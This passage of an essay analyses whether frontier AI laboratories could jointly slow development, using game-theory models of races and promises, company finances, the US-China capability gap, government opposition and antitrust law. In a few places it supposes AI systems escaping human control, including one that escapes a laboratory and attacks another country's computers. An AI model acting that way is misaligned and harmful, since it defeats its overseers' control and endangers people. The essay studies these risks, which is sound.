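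Contracts can keep people quiet. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit. Fortune (2025) reported Markov's declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of OpenAI's practice of forcing people who left to sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticize the company. Markov's declaration shows that former employees can bring distrust to a new laboratory as well as useful information. Some companies also combine very high pay with strict noncompete agreements, which restrict work for a rival, according to Fortune (2025). Of the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the first day, 267, almost a quarter, did so anonymously. Some may have disliked publicity, but others may have worried about their careers, even with their employers' endorsement.

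Researchers can be ambitious for their laboratory as well as for themselves. The people who spoke to Nolan about the departures from DeepMind mentioned low morale and growing frustration over Google's position in the AI race, as well as money. A laboratory that slowed down alone would give its best researchers the same reason to leave, and its competitors would be eager to hire them.

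## When a promise between rivals holds

Slowing down alone puts a laboratory at a disadvantage, so a leader who wants to slow down will want rivals to promise the same. Whether they would keep the promise depends on their characters, how much they could gain by breaking it, and how soon the others would find out. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can combine these factors in a simple case.

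### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two companies decide every quarter whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each earns R that quarter. If both race, each earns P. If only one races, it earns T and the other earns S. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. If the companies make this choice only once, each earns more by racing whatever the other does, because T > R and P > S. Both therefore race and earn P, though each would have earned the larger R if both had held back.

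Companies that meet every quarter can do better, because each can respond to what the other did. Suppose each promises to hold back until it discovers the other is racing, and then to race forever. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger. Its strength depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a company values the next quarter compared with this one. It also depends on the detection lag k, the number of quarters between a defection and its discovery.

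A company that keeps the promise earns R every quarter, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. A company that defects earns T for k quarters and P in every quarter after that, which is worth [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as profitable when

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Here T − R is what a company adds to a quarter's earnings by racing in secret, and T − P is how far those earnings fall once the other company races too.

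Let T = 10, R = 6 and P = 3. These numbers are invented. The right-hand side is then 4/7, or about 0.57. If a defection were discovered after one quarter, even a fairly impatient company with a δ of 0.6 would keep its promise. δ must be at least 0.83 if discovery takes three quarters, and at least 0.87 if it takes four. A company with a δ of 0.95 would keep its promise at any lag up to ten quarters.

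But suppose the race has a 10 percent chance of ending each quarter, after which all payoffs are zero. The next quarter then counts for only 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 as much as this one. The promise holds if discovery takes three quarters, because 0.855³ is 0.625, which is above 4/7. It fails if discovery takes four, because 0.855⁴ is only 0.534. Keeping the promise is worth 41.4 in total, while breaking it is worth 38.8 if discovery takes three quarters and 43.2 if it takes four. An embedded evaluator who noticed a forbidden training run one quarter earlier could therefore make the promise hold.

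The promise is also more likely to hold because nobody knows when the competition will end. If both companies knew which quarter was the last, neither would have any reason to hold back in it, since no punishment could follow. Knowing that, neither would hold back in the quarter before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier quarter, back to the first.

### When racing itself is the danger

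The example assumes that the 10 percent risk exists whatever the companies do. Suppose instead that it is the risk of a disaster that ruins both of them, and that it exists only while somebody is racing. Keeping the promise is then worth 6/(1 − 0.95) = 120, while racing in secret is worth at most 69, even if nobody ever finds out. Self-interest alone would lead both companies to keep the promise, as long as both believed in the risk.

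*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes a more realistic version, in which two companies can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company earns more as its own models improve and less as its rival's improve.

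Fudenberg and Koh find that no promise to keep pace with safety can last if the danger is low. If the danger is high enough, such a promise can last no matter how long cheating stays hidden. At levels in between, either mutual racing or mutual pacing can last, but pacing may survive only if cheating is detected soon enough. A company that cheats builds a lead before it is detected, and its rival can't close the gap afterward by racing at the same speed.

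In the middle range, a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's worked cases, a leading company earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races immediately. That 1.5 percent difference is enough to make it race, though it would prefer pacing if it expected the rival to slow down too. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster and companies are more patient. Fudenberg and Koh consider only two companies. They also assume that the companies ignore harm to everyone else, so leaders who care about the public may find restraint easier than the model suggests.

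It therefore matters a good deal how dangerous the leaders really think racing is. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in October that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). A prospectus is weak evidence of belief, because lawyers like to list every risk they can think of. But the blogger Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thought Anthropic had played down the danger to sound like a normal company.

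### What friendship can change

The condition for restraint assumes that the other company is keeping its promise. A leader who is unsure of this also has to consider S, the payoff for holding back while the other races. In an example that uses the invented numbers again, with S = 0, an effective δ of 0.855 and a lag of three quarters, the rival either honors the pact or races in secret from the first day. The leader should then hold back only if at least 75 percent sure that the rival is honest. With a lag of one quarter, 18 percent would be enough, so better monitoring reduces the trust a pact needs. Hassabis and Amodei may trust each other enough for a three-quarter lag, but Altman and Amodei almost certainly do not.

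Friends may also learn of a broken promise sooner. A private call, or a remark from a researcher who has changed employers, could shorten the lag from four quarters to three. But a leader who broke a promise to a friend would take particular care to hide it from them.

Betraying a friend also brings shame and the loss of the friend's respect. With a lag of four quarters, breaking the promise is worth about 1.8 more than keeping it, so a leader who values a friend's respect at more than that would keep the promise. This gain is a little less than a third of what a company earns in one quarter of joint restraint. As a rough guide to scale, the same fraction of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is about $5 billion. Shareholders would be unlikely to give that up to preserve a chief executive's friendship. But the chief executive would receive only part of the money and suffer all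 of the shame, so may be more reluctant to cheat than the shareholders would like.

Friendship can also weaken a promise. A grim trigger deters cheating only if the cheat expects retaliation, and a friend may be too ready to accept an excuse. Enemies would retaliate readily, but they might do it by mistake. Altman, for example, brought forward ChatGPT's release because of a rumor about a chatbot that Anthropic was in fact holding back.

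Friendship between two leaders leaves some problems unsolved. Either company can still win customers by racing, neither leader can see what is running in the other's data center, and the friendship does not restrain developers who made no promise.

### A race with one winner

In the repeated game, the companies can punish each other later. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models a race with a single, final winner. In it, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than risk-taking.

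A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that suits it best, given what the others choose.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each sets s at µ/(en), or at 1 if that figure is higher than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

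| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge adds danger because a team can then tell when cutting corners will help it win. A leading team that sees a rival close behind drops some precautions to stay in front, while one with a wide lead can keep them. There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and µ is high enough, adding teams lowers the danger, since the winner is then likely to be capable enough not to need to take risks. And if µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

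Enmity (e) in this model is closer to fear of a rival's success than to dislike, since a leader can despise a rival without thinking that the rival's success would be a catastrophe. Sutskever and Brockman's fear in 2017 that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship" is nearer to enmity in this sense. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. The founders of the frontier laboratories have more often done the opposite by forming new teams.

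The result on information seems to conflict with the repeated game, where companies need to know what their rivals are doing. But a pact requires them to know only whether a rival is keeping to the agreed pace. An evaluator could report that without revealing how capable the rival's unreleased models are, though it would be hard in practice to avoid hinting at it. Secrecy can also get in the way of building trust, as Armstrong and colleagues point out. Nobody can measure µ or e for the real laboratories, so the percentages are useful for comparing rows, not as forecasts.

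### What OpenAI and Anthropic have at stake

Anthropic first proposed to sell its shares at $70 to $78 but sold them at $83, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The shares began trading on 19 November. The initial public offering was the largest in history, ahead of SpaceX's, according to Combs' *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). Together with a private sale of shares to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies, the offering raised $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That total includes extra shares sold after the $81.3 billion first reported. On 1 December the share price passed $110, which would value the company at about $2 trillion.

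OpenAI is having a harder time raising money. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it had expected. It later cut both targets and had not completed the smaller round by 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
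| Valuation | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price | $1.25 trillion sought |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Latest fundraising | $119.5 billion | Up to $20 billion sought |
| Stock market listing | 19 November 2026 | Expected in the first half of 2027 |

The companies' different accounting methods make Anthropic's lead in revenue look somewhat larger than it is.

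In the repeated game, much of T, the payoff for breaking the promise while the rival keeps it, comes from customers who would switch to the company with the better model. Both companies' revenue grew by about 50 percent in the third quarter. If Anthropic could repeat that growth, and if the growth depended on new models, pausing for a quarter would cost it more than $8 billion in revenue the next quarter. But such growth is not reliable. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months before.

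Spending commitments make even a joint slowdown expensive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, nearly 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company must grow a great deal to pay for them. A pact that reduced both companies' sales would lower R. If R fell from 6 to 5 in the invented example, with the effective δ still 0.855, the promise would still hold with a lag of two quarters but no longer with a lag of three.

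A company short of money may also be less patient. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its offering, by Mowshowitz's count. OpenAI still has to persuade investors, and a striking new model this quarter might help it more than a safer industry in two years would. People may also take more risks when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this effect in human participants, though a laboratory experiment cannot reproduce the pressures on a company of OpenAI's size.

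Altman gave safety as a reason for putting off OpenAI's listing. In September he called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" and said OpenAI felt no pressure to do so (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). But in August Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had told staff to expect a listing in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Safety may have been the deciding reason for the delay, but it was probably not the only one.

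While OpenAI stays private, it avoids the stock market's reaction to quarterly results, but it still faces pressure from investors, who by Garfinkle's account have put in more than $180 billion over the years and have yet to see a listing. Being public could help a pact slightly, because listed companies have to publish their accounts every quarter. Rivals could then spot a sudden rise in spending on computing power, though they could not see what the computers were training.

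### Whether a leader can deliver

A leader who makes a promise also has to get the company to keep it. Outside shareholders cannot easily stop Amodei, because Anthropic's seven co-founders control most of the votes. But he is only one of the seven, and the trust that elects most of the directors can also remove them. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

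Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This gives them a legal argument for giving up some profit for safety. It does not oblige them to slow down, and Anthropic has given investors reason to expect that it won't do so alone. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will accept embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but wants the rest of pacing to apply to the whole industry. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, which is the work a pact would most need to slow.

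Altman's position depends more on other people's support. If he promised a slowdown that cut the value of employees' shares, he could not count on them to rescue him again as they did in 2023. A nonprofit with a charitable mission controls OpenAI, but the company has changed its mission statement six times in nine years and dropped the word "safely" when it restructured (Gioino, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, 2026). The restructuring came with an agreement with state attorneys general in October 2025. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the company's structure got in the way of a listing at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement.

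Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind, so Kavukcuoglu and Pichai would have to carry out any promise he made, and neither of them shared the stage with Amodei at Davos. Unlike a contract, a friendship between two chief executives cannot bind a company after its chief executive leaves. Zuckerberg is probably among the best placed to keep a promise of restraint because he holds a majority of Meta's votes, but he has some of the weakest personal ties to the other leaders.

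### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, OpenAI promised to help, instead of competing with, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI left the details to be agreed case by case, and suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

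This promise makes sense in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race. The leading team cuts its precautions because another team is close behind, so it can be more careful if that team drops out. The repeated game shows why the promise would be hard to keep. OpenAI would have to act on it when the race was nearly over and OpenAI was about to lose, with little time left for anyone to reward it for stepping aside or punish it for refusing.

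OpenAI also kept the power to decide whether a rival qualified. It could always say that a rival was not safe enough or not close enough. No rival had promised anything in return. Employees might have resisted too, given their anger at the 2023 proposal to merge with Anthropic.

In April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles for OpenAI. They leave out the promise to step aside and imply that the company will put staying competitive first, according to index.vn. *Their principles*, a critical commentary that calls the old promise the "merge clause", adds that the charter mentioned AGI 12 times, compared with twice in the new document. A competitor would be unwise to count on the promise, though OpenAI could argue that leaving it out did not withdraw it.

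A contractual promise did not last either. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison found that this provision appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

A company might be more willing to step aside if it received shares in the project it was helping, because it would then profit from that project's success. Google already has some protection of this kind through its stake in Anthropic, but OpenAI would have to negotiate a stake with Amodei.

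## Rivals and states outside the circle

If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all kept a promise to slow down, Meta and DeepSeek could still continue at full speed. Governments that see AI as a source of national power might also press the four companies to speed up again. The value of such a pact depends on how soon an outsider could build whatever the members were holding back. A two-year lead over the best outsider would give the members up to two years for safety work, but a two-month lead would give them very little time.

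### American companies with weaker ties

Mark Zuckerberg was not among the four leaders who endorsed pacing on 12 September, and within days he publicly opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). But he has also advised using most computing power for customers. If Meta did this, it would have less left for AI that improves itself, a form of restraint that would not need anyone else's agreement.

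But Meta is also well placed to benefit from a pause at the other companies. It is spending heavily on AI and already attracts many researchers from DeepMind. A pause would give the most impatient researchers at those companies another reason to join Meta.

Meta is connected to the other laboratories mostly through staff who have moved between companies, such as Luke Metz. The founders of the younger laboratories are themselves well connected. Discovery Loop might be the hardest of these to include, since its purpose is to automate research.

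A law could cover all these companies whether or not their leaders got along. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on governments to require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do. But an American law could not make DeepSeek slow its research in China.

### How far the Chinese laboratories trail

Estimates of the Chinese lag vary with the date and the method:

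| Estimate | Period or date | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Average over the previous 12 months | 10 to 15% in performance |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | May 2026 | 9% in performance |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% in performance |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% in performance |
| Mozilla, for open-weight models | Undated | 4 months |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Could grow to 9 months |

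The Bloomberg figures come from *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), which attributes part of the change to Zhipu AI. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model completes programming tasks by itself. Bloomberg's analyst then concluded from Moonshot's Kimi that Zhipu's success was not a one-off. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports the smallest gap, but the newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and has a reason to favor a flattering number.

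Mozilla's estimate, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, covers models that anyone can download. The gap may now be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, points to American export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

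Percentage gaps in test scores and lags in months can't be converted into each other. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores bunch together even if one model is much more capable. Comparisons of public models also miss models that a laboratory uses only internally. For a pact, the lag in months is more useful, and four to nine months is a reasonable working range.

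### How much of the progress is copying

In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, which tries to explain why Chinese models are so close to American ones when Chinese companies have so much less computing power. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the paper cites an estimate that Huawei's total computing capacity will be 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, and attributes the small gap between the models to smuggled chips, Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers, and systematic distillation.

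Anthropic loses business to cheap Chinese models, so it benefits from any policy that weakens them. Bloomberg Intelligence stresses a different cause, a leaner approach that gets more out of scarce chips but may sacrifice some performance. Developers outside China use distillation too. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* mentions a Chinese Academy of Sciences study that reportedly found high levels of it in most leading models other than Claude and Gemini.

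Nobody has a good estimate of how much Chinese progress comes from copying. *America First*, an online essay, proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on what American models have already shown in public, and says its own argument is speculation without that number. If Chinese laboratories fall further behind once the crackdown cuts off their access to American outputs, copying probably mattered a good deal. But the government is also restricting their access to chips, so it will be hard to tell the two effects apart.

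### The argument from the American lead

In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei agreed with the objection that China would jump ahead and win if America slowed itself down, calling it "absolutely correct". In his September essay, he nevertheless argues that American companies can slow down by as much as their lead, but that if they slow by more, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could overtake them. Joliot made a similar point in 1939 about whom a pact covers, though he concluded that a partial pact was not worth joining.

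Suppose American companies have a six-month lead and cut their pace in half while Chinese companies carry on as before. The lead then shrinks by half a month each month and is gone after 12 months. In that time the Americans make six months' worth of normal progress, so they gain six months for safety work. A milder or harsher slowdown would change how long the lead lasts, but the time gained would still equal the original lead.

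Amodei writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A lead of four to nine months would allow a delay of at most nine months, and using the whole lead would let China catch up. He also writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, which can be true only if something slows China as well.

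The slowdowns under discussion are much smaller, however. In November Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five. Those estimates are very uncertain, but a lead at the upper end of the range would be long enough for either delay.

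Lifland thinks that such a delay would be far too short. He estimates that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he says the American lead is "nowhere near that long", so a deal with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the negotiations failed, it would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. That plan uses up part of the lead before anyone knows whether China will agree, which is the risk that most worries Amodei's critics in Washington.

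### Ways to stretch the lead

*America First* offers one reply to Amodei's calculation. If Chinese laboratories learn from American models, they will have less to learn when American progress slows. Suppose a third of Chinese progress depends on American progress. If the American laboratories halve their pace, the Chinese pace falls by a sixth, so a six-month lead lasts 18 months and gains nine months for safety work. More generally, if the dependent share is d, the time gained is the lead divided by 1 − d.

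Export controls could also prolong the lead by slowing Chinese laboratories, whatever the Americans do. If controls cut the Chinese pace by a quarter while the Americans worked at half speed, a six-month lead would last two years. If the Americans also slowed by a quarter, the lead would not shrink.

The table gives the months gained for safety work when American companies halve their pace. The one-third and one-quarter are invented.

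| American lead now | Chinese pace unchanged | A third of Chinese progress depends on American progress | Export controls cut the Chinese pace by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 months | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 9 months | 9 | 13.5 | 18 |

The first reply has a practical weakness, because Chinese laboratories could keep learning from models that American companies had already released, and their progress might not slow for some months. *America First* adds that American companies could slow their public releases much more than their internal progress. That would protect their lead but do little about the danger of AI that improves itself.

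Anthropic has long favored the second reply. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate hearing on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that closing the loopholes on chips and distillation would create a lead of 12 to 24 months, which matches the year or two Amodei wants. The forecast comes from a company that has campaigned for those measures, and smugglers have found ways around the existing controls.

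Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage is computing power, which a lead measured in months does not capture. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this could let the American laboratory do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, so it could cut its pace almost in half and still keep up. Even with equally good models, American companies could run about nine times as much AI in the economy and, if necessary, the military.

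Chinese laboratories were catching up for much of 2026, though they should have been falling further behind if American laboratories really work 1.9 times as fast. This suggests that copying, efficiency or smuggled chips made up for most of the difference. Parrack partly agrees, calling the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can distill the models, steal their weights or copy secret methods. He thinks that laboratories should use a slower pace to improve their security. He also considers whether China might pool its computers in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

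Parrack adds that a slowdown may lose less time than it seems, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A company that took more care might have avoided some of those delays. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules safety advocates commonly request would cost perhaps 1 to 2 percent, compared with America's tenfold advantage in computing power. That is a good answer to people who oppose any regulation because of China, but a pact that halved the pace of research would set the labs back far more.

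### Whether a Chinese lead would be a disaster

Amodei limits how far he would slow down because he thinks a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. He argues that Chinese projects could lose control of their AI, a risk American companies are trying to prevent, and that if they kept control, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but thinks Amodei has asserted this danger more than he has demonstrated it. To build drones, a country needs factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers, not just a slightly better model, and it could lead in some of these while trailing in others. Bauschard also finds it odd that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but assumes it would obey the Chinese government.

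A large American lead is also dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if China's leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might attack American interests or move against Taiwan before the advantage became permanent. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions whether the next two years will be decisive, noting that Amodei had already sketched a similar pair of scenarios in January 2025. If the contest lasts for decades, being briefly behind matters less, and American companies could accept a delay longer than their current lead.

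### Personal ties across the Pacific

A few ties connect the Chinese laboratories to the Western ones. Amodei spent about a year at the Silicon Valley laboratory of Baidu, the Chinese search company, before he joined Google. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where Ruslan Salakhutdinov was one of his supervisors. Salakhutdinov, like Sutskever, had been a doctoral student of Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent in 2025. But Liang Wenfeng, who studied in Hangzhou and built DeepSeek out of his own hedge fund, has no comparable history in an American laboratory.

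These links are weaker than those among former colleagues at OpenAI. Two people who share a supervisor's supervisor might answer each other's calls, but they would have little reason to rely on each other's promises. The companies have also grown more distant. In September 2025, according to Chhabra, Anthropic barred companies anywhere in the world from using its models if they were majority-owned by companies based in China or other restricted countries.

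Amodei's support for export controls has made him unpopular with some Chinese engineers. One engineer quoted by Geopolitechs said to him, "Blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter." The engineers also complained about Altman, Zuckerberg and Wang, so a friendlier American chief executive might be hard to find.

Scientists outside the companies have closer contacts. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS, bring together Chinese and Western researchers who fear extreme risks from AI. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* describes four meetings:

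- Oxford, 2023: participants called for global action on AI safety.
- Beijing, 2024: they recommended red lines that AI development should not cross.
- Venice, 2024: they called AI safety a "global public good".
- Shanghai, July 2025: Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others discussed AI that does not follow human intentions, and urged international cooperation.

Yao signed the first three statements and Hinton the second and third, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Yao is a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Hinton is a retired professor. Yoshua Bengio, another prominent participant, founded an AI institute in Montreal. All three are highly respected in the field, and Yao and Hinton have taught people who now build frontier models. But none of them runs a laboratory that trains such models, so a signature from Altman or Liang would strengthen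 a pact more.

In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* set out research that countries could pursue together, including how to assess the risk of losing control of an AI system. Rivals can agree on such research fairly easily because it doesn't require them to train fewer or weaker models.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. It credits Pugwash with helping to bring about several treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The comparison gives reason to hope that scientists can contribute, but governments had to sign and enforce those treaties.

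Contact can also be politically damaging. When the Chinese scholar Xue Lan told a United States Senate panel that the AI race was "an inaccurate narrative" and proposed areas of cooperation on safety, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *National Security & Geoeconomics* portrayed the event as the culmination of a foreign influence campaign. The institute is partisan, but an American chief executive who privately discussed a slowdown with a Chinese competitor could expect similar accusations from more powerful people.

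### Governments that want speed

The day after four leaders endorsed a coordinated slowdown, President Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen". He repeated that the United States had to stay ahead of China, because "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, also defended minimal regulation. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Sacks and others accused Jacob Coxon of coordinating with nonprofit groups that want government controls. Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just quit with a widely shared warning about AI, said he had acted on his own.

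On 14 September Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president", and he belittled Amodei (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Trump and his allies considered the companies' fears overblown or self-serving, and Congress was too divided to act.

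Trump's objections need different answers. The calculations above address the fear of losing to China, and suggest that a modest slowdown would not give China the lead. They are irrelevant to anyone who thinks the dangers are imaginary, since even a slowdown with no drawbacks would then be pointless. The suspicion of self-interest is harder to dismiss, because a joint slowdown could also be good for business.

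The companies helped create this opposition. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology firms promoted the contest with China while winning government work. Scale, which Alexandr Wang led before joining Meta, received a $249 million defense deal in 2022. Anthropic's own warnings about a Chinese lead also give Trump a premise for his case against slowing down. He and Amodei agree that China must not win but disagree about how much caution that allows.

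A hostile government can refuse to help, and it can also reward a company that breaks with the others, much as OpenAI gained classified work while Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over Anthropic's limits. The American government also controls the chip exports that Amodei's plan depends on.

Other governments want access to AI more than they want restraint. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before an international meeting in 2026. Governments were the only group whose top priority was building their own capacity, while most other groups put safety first. The American delegate spoke about adoption and economic growth.

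### The incident channel

American and Chinese economic officials discussed early warnings of AI threats in New York shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. On 25 September the White House announced that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Chinese officials confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

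*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. Still, Trump approved a channel for incidents less than two weeks after saying that the events people feared would not happen. A government that rejects a slowdown may accept a smaller precaution, particularly one that leaves its companies free to compete.

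Amodei welcomed the channel and wants the United States to seek further coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". The second aim makes the first harder, because each new restriction on chips gives Chinese officials another reason to doubt that coordination is meant to help them. The channel could still be useful if an AI system escaped from a laboratory and attacked computers in the other country, since a quick call might keep the victims from mistaking an accident for an act of war. But the channel would not reveal to either government that a laboratory in the other country was secretly training a more powerful model.

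## Whether competition law allows rivals to agree on restraint

An agreement to slow down could be illegal even if every American laboratory joined it and all their leaders meant to keep it. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) is meant to stop rivals from cooperating at their customers' expense, and a joint promise to delay better products resembles the agreements it forbids most strictly.

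### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They mostly use two tests.

The stricter test covers agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. These are illegal per se, which means that once a plaintiff proves the companies made such an agreement, the court will not consider whether they had a good reason.

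Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their effects on competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit.

A promise to hold back models could easily look like an agreement to limit output, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Courts usually condemn such agreements automatically, but they make exceptions. In 1984 the Supreme Court declined to automatically condemn college football's limits on televised games, because teams cannot play at all without agreeing on some rules, though it then struck down the limits under the rule of reason. Laboratories could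 not easily use that argument, since each already sells models on its own. They might do better to argue that judges have too little experience with safety pauses to condemn them automatically.

### How courts infer an agreement

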